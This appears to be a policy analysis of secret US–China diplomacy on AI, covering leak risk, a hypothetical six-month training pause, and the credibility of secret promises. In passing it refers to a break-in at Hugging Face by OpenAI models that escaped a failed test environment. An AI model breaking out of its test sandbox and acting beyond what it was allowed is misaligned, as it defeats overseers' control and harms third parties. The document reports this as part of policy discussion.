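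The Communist Party has other ways to influence companies, and an American president has no equivalent. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate party organisations, and since 2021 a state-backed investor has held a 1 percent stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's public share sale two days before the listing, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Chinese AI executives are unlikely to forget that, and a quiet instruction not to train a particular model would probably be enough to stop them.

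Beijing also limits foreign travel by people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might give away secrets or that the Americans might detain one as a bargaining chip. The Information reported around the same time that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, could not travel freely because the company was holding their passports. Such limits help Beijing keep a secret and make it harder for Chinese engineers to meet American ones without official approval.

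A government can have power over companies without knowing everything they do. Chinese firms rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, and a company that worked hard to get computing power may not want to tell its own regulators how much it has. If Beijing promised to limit training, the limit would have to cover Chinese companies' runs in Malaysia or the Gulf.

### Models nobody can recall

Neither government can control open-weight models once they are released, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove the safeguards. A letter like the one Anthropic received would not stop people from using them, because there is no central service to shut down. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, partly to protect freedom of speech.

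China would have to do more than the United States to limit open models, because its companies publish more of their best ones. In July Xi urged countries to take the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Beijing could tell a company not to publish its next model, but that would conflict with a policy that wins China users and goodwill in poorer countries. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open models out of the talks.

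American testers can download an open-weight Chinese model and find out what it can do, so Washington doesn't need to ask Beijing. But Beijing can't promise that nobody will misuse the model. A bargain about such models would have to take effect before publication, when outsiders know least about them.

Retraining an existing model also takes far less computing power than building a new one, so a limit on large training runs would not stop a small group from improving a strong published model on modest equipment.

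### Companies that talk to China themselves

Companies sometimes act without waiting for their governments. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva, at meetings arranged by the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation. The Financial Times revealed the talks in January 2024 and reported that officials in Washington, London and Beijing had known about them. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part.

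These were Track Two meetings, although the newspaper called them secret diplomacy. The participants discussed technical cooperation and ideas for that autumn's Bletchley summit. The American side included people who trained frontier models, but the Chinese side mostly did not, so the two groups could not have exchanged promises about their own systems.

In 2026 Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. Its terms already barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using any of its models. The refusal is understandable because a tool that finds software flaws can also help people attack software. But it meant that a private company decided on China's access to one of the most sensitive American technologies. No law clearly settled the question, because remote use of a model may not count as an export. An envoy who wanted to offer supervised access to Mythos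 as part of a bargain would have needed Anthropic's consent.

That summer many people in the industry began asking governments to step in. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading American laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, especially if AI systems start to design their own successors, but did not yet call for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

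The pressure grew in September. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Amodei publicly called for slower development and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Critics replied that the largest laboratories were volunteering to write rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

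After the July statement, Hajdari found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. Eleven days before the statement, Xi had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members that included Russia but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. The AI agreement that Washington and Beijing published in September contains nothing about the pace of development. Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones and have spent years catching up. Chinese officials already tend to see American proposals for limits as traps, and a request to slow down from the companies in the lead is unlikely to change their minds.

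The American executives' position still helps an envoy, because it suggests that some companies would agree to restraint if their rivals did too. An executive might even carry messages, since business leaders regularly meet senior Chinese officials and attract less notice than the national security adviser would. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate without authority with foreign governments in disputes with the United States, but an executive acting for the president would have that authority. Prosecutors have charged only two people under the act and convicted neither.

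Counter-intelligence is a more serious difficulty. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after reports of an affair with a Chinese businesswoman. US authorities suspect her of spying for Beijing, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). That is an allegation, and the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) described the details of the relationship as unclear. Officials with security clearances must report close contacts with foreigners, and investigators check on them. Executives without a clearance have no such duty, although they may know as much that interests a foreign intelligence service. The suspicion put Huang under pressure within days, and he resigned the day after further reports of an affair with an Nvidia executive who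 worked under him. A president who had used an executive in that position as a messenger would have lost the channel and have to wonder what Beijing had learned from it.

### A secret six-month pause

Suppose that after another incident like the Hugging Face break-in, an American and a Chinese envoy secretly agree that for six months no company in either country will train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, ten times California's legal threshold for a frontier model. The two governments would use the time to compare safety tests, and neither would have to admit slowing down.

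The number of companies that have to know about the pause depends on the size limit for training runs. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, it performs about 6.4 × 10²¹ in six months (about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds). A run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore need about 160,000 chips working for the full six months. A company with fewer chips could not finish such a run before the pause ended, so nobody would need to tell it. With a limit of 10²⁶, a company would need only about 16,000 chips, and many more companies would have to know. A pause with a higher limit is easier to keep secret but allows more training to continue.

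With the high limit, the American list would probably contain seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the September accord, but they own large data centres and rent computing power to other developers.

| Who would have to know | Why | What they could do to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The president, the envoy and a few aides | They make the promise | The president could drop it |
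| The Treasury secretary | He leads the acknowledged AI talks and could contradict the envoy by accident | Object, or resign |
| The director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency | One chairs the White House's AI task force and the other runs the model tests, so both would notice | Object |
| The commerce secretary | He signs the export letters that are the government's best threat | Refuse to use them |
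| The attorney general | The pause could break competition law | Decline to promise immunity |
| Each company's chief executive | Only they can cancel the run | Refuse |
| Some of each company's directors | A cancelled run can waste billions of dollars | Overrule the chief executive |
| Each company's heads of research, computing and finance, and its chief lawyer | They plan the run, pay for it and answer for its legality | Resign, or report it to a regulator |

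Ten officials and six people at each of the seven companies make 52 people on the American side alone, whereas Nixon, Kissinger and a few aides were enough in January 1971. More people would join the 52 if the new external auditors asked why a planned model had disappeared from the schedule.

Most of the people in the table could only object, but any one of the seven chief executives could end the pause by refusing, because the others would not hold back while a rival kept training. For this reason, the experts Nolan consulted think that no company can credibly slow down alone, and they say the companies want an outside party to check on everyone. Each chief executive would therefore ask for proof that the other six had agreed, so the envoy's side would be running a second secret negotiation at home during the first.

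Competition law makes that second negotiation risky, because rivals who agree to limit what they produce can face criminal charges and private lawsuits. Ball and Frazier point out that the Defense Production Act allows companies to make joint arrangements that competition law might otherwise forbid. The section that allows this does not expire with most of the Act. But the official in charge has to send Congress a copy of the agreement, and the attorney general has to publish a finding in the Federal Register that no option less harmful to competition would work. The clearest legal route to a joint pause is therefore public. The attorney general could privately promise not to prosecute, but that would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

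Obligations to investors also make a secret pause harder. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all report to shareholders quarterly, so a six-month pause would span at least one report and usually two. The companies don't have to announce every research decision, but they must not mislead investors, so an executive could not tell analysts during the pause that the next model was on schedule. California's law also forbids developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

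Some things would make the pause easier to hide. Customers see a new model only months after training, so they might notice nothing until the pause was over. Companies could keep their chips busy by running existing models for paying customers. In the summer of 2026 a company could have blamed any delay on the government's restrictions, and many people would have believed it. Its own engineers would be harder to fool, although many of them had just signed a statement in favour of being able to slow down. The next section discusses how long so many people could keep quiet.

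In China, the leadership could probably impose the same pause on Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek without asking for their consent. It would still have to tell managers and engineers at those companies, and Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, would have the same trouble with investors. The pause would also disrupt the Chinese companies less, because they have fewer chips and so fewer runs of that size to cancel. If the deal became public, American critics would object to that imbalance first.

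Fewer people would need to know about a more modest version. The White House could ask each chief executive separately whether the company planned a run above the limit in the next six months. If all seven said no, the envoy could tell Beijing that the president expected no such run before a given date, and ask for the same assurance about Chinese companies. Nobody would have agreed to cancel anything, and the companies would have made no agreement with one another. Nixon was in a similar position in 1971, when he promised not to start missile sites that he had no plans to build. The difference is that a company could change its mind in the second month. The president could then warn Beijing, but he would have no clear legal power to stop the run.

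## Whether a channel can survive leaks

If one of the 52 Americans who would have to know about a secret pause talked to a reporter, the damage would depend on what the reporter learned. A leak could reveal that the two governments are talking, what one of them has offered, or what they have agreed to.

### What each kind of leak destroys

A leak that reveals only that talks exist usually does the least harm. The two governments can no longer deny the contact, and opponents have time to organise before the talks produce a result that could answer their objections. In July 1971, a report that Kissinger was on his way to Beijing would have caused a sensation, and Nixon might have had to call off the trip. Washington and Beijing now hold acknowledged talks on AI, so a report of secret ones would surprise few people. It would mostly hurt the officials who run the acknowledged talks, because their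 counterparts would know that the real bargaining was happening elsewhere.

A leaked offer is harder for a channel to survive. The government that made the offer has to disown it or defend it. Disowning it teaches the other side not to rely on the envoy, while defending it means making a public concession and getting nothing in return. If the press reported that a president had offered Beijing better chips in exchange for safety tests, Congress could move to ban the export licences before Beijing answered. Beijing would also find the offer harder to accept, because everyone could see what it was getting for opening its laboratories.

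Once the two sides have an agreement that could leak, each has gained something and has a reason to stand by it. If the leaders meant to publish it within weeks, they lose only the surprise and some control over how people first hear of it. If they meant to hide it for good, a leak does more damage because the concealment becomes a scandal of its own. Kissinger's assurances to Zhou about Taiwan were meant to stay hidden, and they held partly because the transcripts stayed closed for thirty years. Exposure of the six-month pause would also cause a scandal, since shareholders, smaller competitors and Congress would all have reason to feel deceived.

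### Who leaks

The best-known leakers are officials trying to stop a policy they oppose. Supporters also leak, to claim credit or to make it awkward for a president to back out. Telling fewer people protects the secret but also excludes people who would have caught mistakes. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump spiked his own guns in the information war around Iran*, White House officials used to listen to Trump's phone calls to draft the official readouts, and the practice ended after he complained of leaks. With fewer listeners, fewer people can say afterwards what a leader promised.

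Vetting staff cannot protect a channel from leaks by a president who wants to announce a success early. During the 2026 talks with Iran, officials told CNN that Trump's public posts had hurt the negotiations. One of them said that by "negotiating through social media" Trump had implied that Iran had agreed to things it had not yet accepted, according to The New Republic's *Trump Press Sec Goes Full Cult as Damning War Leaks Humiliate Him*.

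Company staff are a newer leak risk. An official who discloses classified information can go to prison, while an engineer who hears about a cancelled training run may be bound only by an employment contract. The engineer may also think the public ought to know, because the deal seems too weak or seems to give China an advantage. People in the industry already talk to the press about diplomacy. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, two industry sources told a newspaper that insiders were advising the administration to seek narrow deals with China on specific risks instead of one sweeping agreement (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*).

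Foreign interception can do damage even without publicity. In the Salt Typhoon operation, hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security broke into American telephone networks and spied on the unencrypted calls and texts of scores of senior officials and political figures. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* notes that American officials regard this as the sort of espionage the United States also carries out. China would already know about the back-channel talks, but it would gain a great deal from hearing the American envoy and the president discuss how many chips they were really prepared to license. A third country that intercepted the same call might prefer to publish it.

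The other side can also leak on purpose, and a negotiator who is losing has the most reason to. When WikiLeaks published a draft environment chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, The Conversation's *Trans-Pacific Partnership’s toothless environment chapter gets the Wikileaks treatment* argued that someone under pressure inside the talks wanted outside voices to help them hold out. Beijing could similarly use a leaked chip offer as proof that Washington no longer believed in its own export controls.

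### A simple model, and why not to trust it

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it each month. If *n* people know it, the probability that they keep it for *m* months is 0.99 raised to the power *n* × *m*.

| People who know | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 60 | 0.16 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |

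A Kissinger-style circle has roughly eight people, while the American list for the six-month pause, plus a handful of Chinese officials, comes to sixty.

The arithmetic assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk, that the risk is the same every month, and that one person's decision has no effect on another's. It also assumes that the group stays the same size, that a single leak would expose the secret, and that no outsider discovers it.

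On these assumptions, the risk of exposure depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, so twenty people for three months run the same risk as sixty people for one. The chance of exposure reaches one half after about 69 person-months. In the earlier example, which also used invented numbers, a president's private offer of chips for testing was worth making as long as the chance of a leak stayed below 43 percent. Eight people would reach that level after seven months, and sixty people after four weeks. If voters punished a hidden failure twice as hard, the limit fell to 21 percent, which eight people would reach in three months and sixty in twelve days.

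A channel is much more likely to stay secret if most people join late. If eight people know for the first two months and the other 52 join for the third, the chance of no leak is 47%, compared with 16% if all 60 know from the start.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to leak. If one person in a hundred were certain to talk within a month and the other ninety-nine never would, the average risk in the first month would still be 1 percent. But sixty people would then keep the secret for six months with probability 0.55 instead of 0.03, because a group that gets through the first month contains no leakers and can keep the secret indefinitely. If real groups are closer to this second case, choosing people carefully matters more than finishing quickly.

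An attempt to measure leak rates comes from a researcher at Oxford, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that huge scientific conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not have lasted. In that model the chance that *N* people have exposed a secret after *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)),

where *p* is each person's chance of leaking in a year. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out.

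| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004 percent |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment from Black men | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004 percent |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245 percent |

A 1 percent monthly risk per person comes to about 11 percent a year, more than 400 times the highest of these rates. With the FBI figure, sixty people would have a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret for six months. With the PRISM figure, they would almost never fail, and about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure. Much the same model therefore puts the chance of hiding the pause at 3 percent with the 1 percent monthly risk and at 99 percent with the FBI figure.

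Neither number is a forecast. The 1 percent is a round figure with no data behind it. Grimes's rates are very low partly because the head counts are deliberately generous, to give the supposed conspirators every advantage. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case, for example, are the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing of the programme. The choice of cases pushes the rates up, because a secret that nobody ever exposed can't appear in the sample. Still, Grimes thinks the true rates are more likely to be higher than the estimates, because even small conspiracies like Watergate came out quickly.

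Most people who knew these secrets had careers in the agency concerned and little to gain from talking, whereas an arms or AI negotiation has organised opponents and reporters assigned to it. Grimes also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as interception. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which later applied the model, treats leaks as "memoryless", meaning the risk is the same at any time. In diplomacy the risk almost certainly rises before a summit, when more officials are drafting papers and more reporters are calling them.

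### Evidence from trade talks

The best data on leaks from real negotiations concern trade. *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations* (Castle and Pelc, 2019) covers 120 leaks between 2006 and 2015. Most appeared to be attempts to scale back commitments rather than to push governments into more ambitious ones. Leaks grew more common over the decade and clustered around new kinds of legal provision. Most appeared to come from the European Union, and there were more leaks when the average European party, judging by party manifestos, was more opposed to opening markets.

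To see whether leaks work, one study closely followed a leak from the negotiations between Canada and the EU, using trade officials' internal messages and press coverage. The negotiating text drew more negative coverage when it was leaked than when officials released the same text.

For AI, the most worrying result is that leaks cluster around novel provisions, since almost any clause about testing or training limits would be new. But we probably can't use the study to estimate how often a small secret channel would leak, because trade talks are publicly known and involve large delegations that circulate long drafts. The study also covers only leaked positions and texts, and its result on press coverage rests on a single case.

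Other trade cases suggest that a leak can slow a deal without necessarily killing it. *The Art of the Leak*, by the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business lobby, complains that opponents attack leaked positions knowing that officials can't fully answer without breaking their own confidentiality rules. The council, an interested party, said the tactic distracts negotiators and buys time for new attacks but had not yet stopped an agreement. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a treaty on copyright and fake goods, did fail. Leaks had fed the argument over its contents, and in March 2010 the European Parliament voted 633 to 13 to demand openness. Negotiators then published four drafts in the final year of talks. *Spotlight on Trade Talks After WikiLeaks Disclosure* (2013) attributes the failure mainly to objections to the policies themselves, so the leaks probably hurt by showing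 opponents early what they could object to.

Digital files have made leaking easier. A former trade reporter writing for the Council on Foreign Relations recalls that before files were digital, the newsletter Inside U.S. Trade encouraged leaks of negotiating positions but rarely obtained the texts. If an envoy carries no draft, there is much less to leak.

### Three disclosures between Washington and Beijing

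Of three recent disclosures about quiet official talks between the US and China, one was a choice by both governments and two came from newspapers. Because the talks were official, they are weak evidence about a truly secret back channel, but they show how Beijing and Washington respond when a private meeting becomes public.

| Talks | What came out, and how | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, May 2023 | Both governments announced the meeting when it was over | The same two men met again that September |
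| Geneva, December 2024 | The Wall Street Journal reported the meeting and what a Chinese official had hinted, about four months later | Beijing denied the account |
| Plans for AI talks, May 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reported the plan and the likely subjects before the summit | Beijing confirmed the dialogue later that month |

After Vienna nobody had anything to expose, because Sullivan and Wang needed secrecy only until they had finished.

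The Geneva meeting was riskier. In December 2024, weeks before Biden left office, American and Chinese officials spent half a day there discussing cyberattacks. About a dozen people attended, including officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies. Nate Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, led the Americans. They wanted to warn the Chinese that Washington could treat Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American ports, water utilities and other infrastructure, as an act of war. They also wanted to convey their doubts that Xi fully knew what the hackers were doing, which would have been insulting to say in public.

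Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, indicated that the intrusions into U.S. infrastructure resulted from American military support for Taiwan, but he did not say that China was responsible. Most of the American delegation took his remarks as a tacit admission and a warning, according to the Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025). The security expert Bruce Schneier reflected this ambiguity in the title of his blog post, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025).

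The Journal published its story on 10 April 2025, citing current and former American officials. *'Distortion of facts'* (2025), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported the next day that the foreign ministry had rejected the account. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), calls the story "complete disinformation". Within a week, police in Harbin had accused three US agents of cyberattacks on that winter's Asian Winter Games, and the ministry backed the accusation in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents* (2025). The police investigation must have begun before the Journal's story, and the two countries were already in a trade war, so the timing alone doesn't show that the accusation was retaliation.

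Counting only the dozen attendees in the model understates the risk of a leak. Both the Biden White House and Trump's transition team received detailed summaries, and anyone who read one could also have leaked. If fifty people knew for four months and each had a 1 percent chance of leaking per month, the chance of keeping the secret would be only 13 percent, compared with 62 percent for twelve people.

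The leak probably made Chinese officials less willing to speak frankly to Americans. Wang had been a little franker than usual, and an American newspaper named him and reported that he had nearly confessed. But Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the Journal that an official would make such an acknowledgement, even privately, only on instructions from the top of Xi's government. Cary thought Beijing may have wanted the incoming administration to understand what a war over Taiwan would bring. If so, Beijing wanted the message to spread at least within the US government, and Wang's indirect wording let the ministry deny it when it became public.

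The leak about AI talks did much less harm. The Journal reported that Bessent was leading for the Americans, that Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, was helping to set up a channel, and that Washington was waiting for Beijing to name a formal counterpart. The possible subjects were unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by people outside government. According to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, the Chinese embassy replied that China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks. On 10 May, shortly before the summit, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted such a channel. After the summit, senators publicly disagreed about the idea, and James Lankford, a Republican, backed the administration.

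Nobody had to disown the story, because it contained plans and subjects but no concession. It may even have helped by getting Beijing to express willingness in public before the leaders met. Bessent later used the press in the same way deliberately. On 16 September, four days before the Manhattan talks, he said in *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" with China.

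### Building a channel that can stand exposure

Supporters of a secret channel can reply that people can learn from these cases how to design one. The designers of a good channel would assume that it will become public and would limit the damage a leak could do.

The simplest precaution is to keep the secret phase short. Kissinger's Beijing visit had to stay hidden for six days and Sullivan's Vienna meeting for two. A bargain over AI would probably take longer, because specialists would have to work out what a test proves or how large a training run is. But the envoys could settle the outline among a few people and bring in the specialists at the end. In the model, this makes the secret nearly three times as likely to last three months.

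The two sides could also agree in advance on what each will say if a reporter calls. The answer should be dull and true, such as that the two governments discuss AI risks in several settings, as their leaders agreed in September. A cover story like Kissinger's stomach complaint works only if the truth stays hidden until the announcement. If it is exposed earlier, the lie adds to the embarrassment of the leak. The September statements showed that Washington and Beijing can draft language together.

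Castle and Pelc's result on press coverage suggests keeping a text ready to publish, since officials who release a document themselves get more favourable coverage. *EU Commission Prefers Its Own “Leaks” On FTA* (Ermert, 2013) reports that the European Commission did something similar when it opened trade talks with the United States in 2013, publishing several of its initial documents to answer complaints about secrecy. A government can do this with its opening position, which it expects to defend anyway, but not with the fallback position its envoy is privately authorised to accept.

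The last precaution is to put nothing in writing that would embarrass either side. An envoy can ask what Beijing would be willing to test if licences were available, and a question is easier to explain away than a signed proposal. But each side controls only its own notes. Wang Lei presumably gave the Americans in Geneva nothing in writing, and they produced detailed summaries anyway. Vagueness also left them with no statement they could hold Beijing to, although most of them shared the same interpretation. If an envoy only hints at a limit on training runs, the two governments may end up observing different limits.

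These precautions work best for things a leader could defend in public the next day. Kissinger's promises about Taiwan in July 1971 were what Zhou most wanted to hear, but they would not have passed that test. An envoy today who kept to it could ask about chips and testing, compare fears and arrange an emergency contact. An envoy who offered Beijing better chips than Washington already sells would risk the offer appearing in the newspapers before Beijing replied.

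## Whether a secret promise can be believed

An envoy can ask questions without being trusted, but eventually one government has to promise something and the other has to decide whether to act on it. A president who breaks a public promise faces audience costs, such as punishment by voters, and Beijing can take that into account. Voters can't punish him for breaking a secret promise they never heard about. Political scientists call such a promise "cheap talk" because a liar can make it as easily as an honest person.

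Officials often take private statements seriously. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used machine learning to analyse more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. Private Soviet statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, and Soviet actions affected it most. Policymakers hear so many public statements that they struggle to pick out the ones that matter, while a private message is direct and precise. But these findings concern how far Moscow was willing to go in a crisis. A promise of restraint is harder to believe, since a government can benefit from making one it doesn't mean to keep.

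### Why a leader might keep a secret promise

Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that a secret promise can be credible even if a leader gives up nothing to make it. A leader who reassures an enemy in secret usually does so because he faces strong opposition at home. The enemy could then hurt him by telling his opponents. The secret could also get out in ways he can't control, a danger Yarhi-Milo calls "autonomous risk". The enemy can infer that a leader who accepts the risk of exposure probably means well. Yarhi-Milo tests the theory on Nixon's assurances to the Chinese leaders in 1972 and on the Israeli–Palestinian talks that led to the Oslo Accords.

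The theory explains why the enemy might believe in the leader's intentions at the time. It is less clear why he would keep his word a year later, because the secret can come out whether he keeps it or not. He has to expect that the other side will notice a breach and retaliate by talking. Suppose he gains *G* by breaking the promise and loses *E* if the other side exposes it, *d* is the chance that the other side notices the breach, and *r* is the chance that it then goes public. He does better to keep the promise when

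*d* × *r* × *E* > *G*.

If breaking the promise would gain him 5 points and exposure would lose him 20, *d* × *r* must exceed one quarter to deter him. If Beijing would notice a breach half the time, the chance that it then goes public must be more than 50 percent. If it would notice less than a quarter of the time, he would not be deterred even if it were certain to go public.

Beijing may also be reluctant to go public, since it would lose the channel and might have to explain what it had promised in return. *E* is also large only for promises that would embarrass the leader, and a channel designed to survive leaks would avoid those. For example, Beijing would gain leverage over a president from a secret offer of chips much better than those Washington already sells openly, but not from an offer of the same chips.

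Exposure no longer threatens a leader who has left office, but a successor may still keep that leader's secret promise. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, read more than a thousand pages of transcripts of the 1972 talks and told Carter that Nixon had made a "secret pledge" on Taiwan. In May 1978 Carter sent Brzezinski to tell the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States would honour it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China*. Full diplomatic relations followed seven months later, about five years after Kissinger had led Zhou to expect them. Carter also wanted relations with China for his own reasons, and a president who did not might have left the transcripts unread.

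### What Kissinger gave Beijing besides promises

In the Berlin documents, actions influenced the White House most, and a government can also act in secret. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) examines Soviet and American covert aid to fighters in Angola and Afghanistan. It finds that both allies and enemies noticed the aid and drew conclusions from it about the sender's resolve. The aid was credible because the sender had spent resources it could not get back and risked both escalation by the enemy and political trouble at home.

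O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds this persuasive but asks why secret action would not look weak instead. It usually costs less than open action, and a leader who hides an unpopular operation may be planning to drop it if it is exposed. Similarly, if a president will promise restraint on AI only in secret, Beijing may reasonably wonder how long he would stand by the promise if it became public. The evidence from Angola and Afghanistan also does not apply directly to such promises, since it concerns willingness to fight.

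The intelligence that Kissinger gave the Chinese on Soviet forces is a better comparison, because it was meant to reassure them. During the war between India and Pakistan in late 1971, he gave China's ambassador to the United Nations, Huang Hua, details of the Indian forces and offered a briefing on the Soviet ones. Huang did not take it up. In January 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, repeated the offer to Zhou in Beijing, "unilaterally and without any reciprocity", so Zhou did not have to ask for anything.

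Kissinger gave the briefing on the morning of 23 February 1972, during Nixon's visit, to an audience that included Marshal Ye Jianying, one of China's most senior soldiers. He gave figures for the Soviet ground forces, aircraft, missiles and air defences along the Chinese border, and the explosive yields of the warheads on four types of short-range missile. He said that nobody in the US government apart from Nixon and the Americans in the room knew of the briefing, not even the intelligence staff who had prepared the material. Burr records that Ye called the information "very useful" and an "important indication" of American willingness to improve relations.

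Unlike a spoken promise, the briefing was useful at once, and the Chinese army could compare it with what its own scouts saw. It also gave Beijing something to expose, and proof of the briefing could have wrecked the Moscow summit that May, where Nixon was due to conclude the nuclear arms agreements. Dobrynin had already asked Kissinger in August 1971 whether he was passing intelligence to China, and Kissinger had assured him that he would never do anything so "amateurish", as another set of documents edited by Burr shows.

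During the same visit, Nixon told Zhou that the United States would oppose Soviet aggression against China, which amounted to a security guarantee. Kissinger's staff had once studied what Washington could actually do in that case and had come up with only a resolution at the United Nations. Ye could check the briefing, but Zhou had no way of knowing how weak the guarantee was.

The briefings became a regular part of Kissinger's visits. *Statements on the U.S. Tilt Toward China* (Burr 1999) also lists conversations in 1972 and 1973 in which Kissinger told Chinese diplomats about American negotiations with Moscow. By October 1975 relations had worsened, and the Chinese turned down his offer of another special briefing. Secret favours had shown good intentions in 1972, but they could not make up for the slow progress on Taiwan and diplomatic recognition.

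### What an AI envoy could give

Kissinger gave away secrets about a third country, but the most obvious AI secrets are about the giver's own technology, so the giver would lose more by sharing them.

The Center for American Progress suggested that Washington open the September talks with a technical briefing on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and let the Chinese ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, who thinks that honestly showing China what Americans observe, and what they do about it, would be "a huge way to influence China". Much of the story is already public, so the briefing would add details about how the test environment was built and where it failed, what the unreleased model could do, and why OpenAI took days to connect the break-in with its own test. Chinese hackers could use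 the details about the test environment, and Chinese developers could use those about the model. State attorneys general are also investigating OpenAI over the incident, and they would be furious if Beijing received a fuller account than they had. These risks would make the briefing costly in Yarhi-Milo's sense, but the information belongs to OpenAI, whose lawyers would probably object.

Sharing safety test results is a weaker way to build trust. The results reveal a model's weaknesses and capabilities, and the recipient can't tell whether the testers used the strongest version of the model or left out the worst findings. American testers could at least repeat a Chinese test on an open-weight model, but Chinese testers could not repeat an American test on a closed one.

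Sharing information about a third party comes closer to what Kissinger did. David Edelman, who takes part in the Track Two dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries worry about malicious groups acquiring AI that helps with biological weapons or hacking. Washington could warn Beijing about a criminal group preparing an AI-assisted attack on Chinese banks. It could also disclose a serious flaw that an American model had found in software those banks use. Chinese engineers could confirm the flaw within hours, and American intelligence would lose a possible way into Chinese networks.

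Beijing would still have to ask whether a hostile government might do the same to look friendly, for instance by handing over a flaw it no longer needed. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models this problem. Some governments in the model always choose conflict. The others, called "normal", prefer peace if they expect the other side to be peaceful too. For a normal government, mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual conflict is worth 0. If it shows restraint and the other side attacks, it loses *ℓ*. If it attacks a side that shows restraint, it gets *g*, which is less than 1.

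Let *p* be the chance that the other side will show restraint. Restraint is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*ℓ* and conflict is worth *pg*, so a normal government shows restraint when *p* is at least

*ℓ* / (1 + *ℓ* − *g*).

With *g* = 0.5 and the damage from being cheated at *ℓ* = 1, a country needs to be 67 percent sure that the other side will keep its promise. If *ℓ* rises to 4, it needs to be 89 percent sure. A country that paused its AI training while its rival secretly continued could lose a great deal, so it would want to be very sure before pausing.

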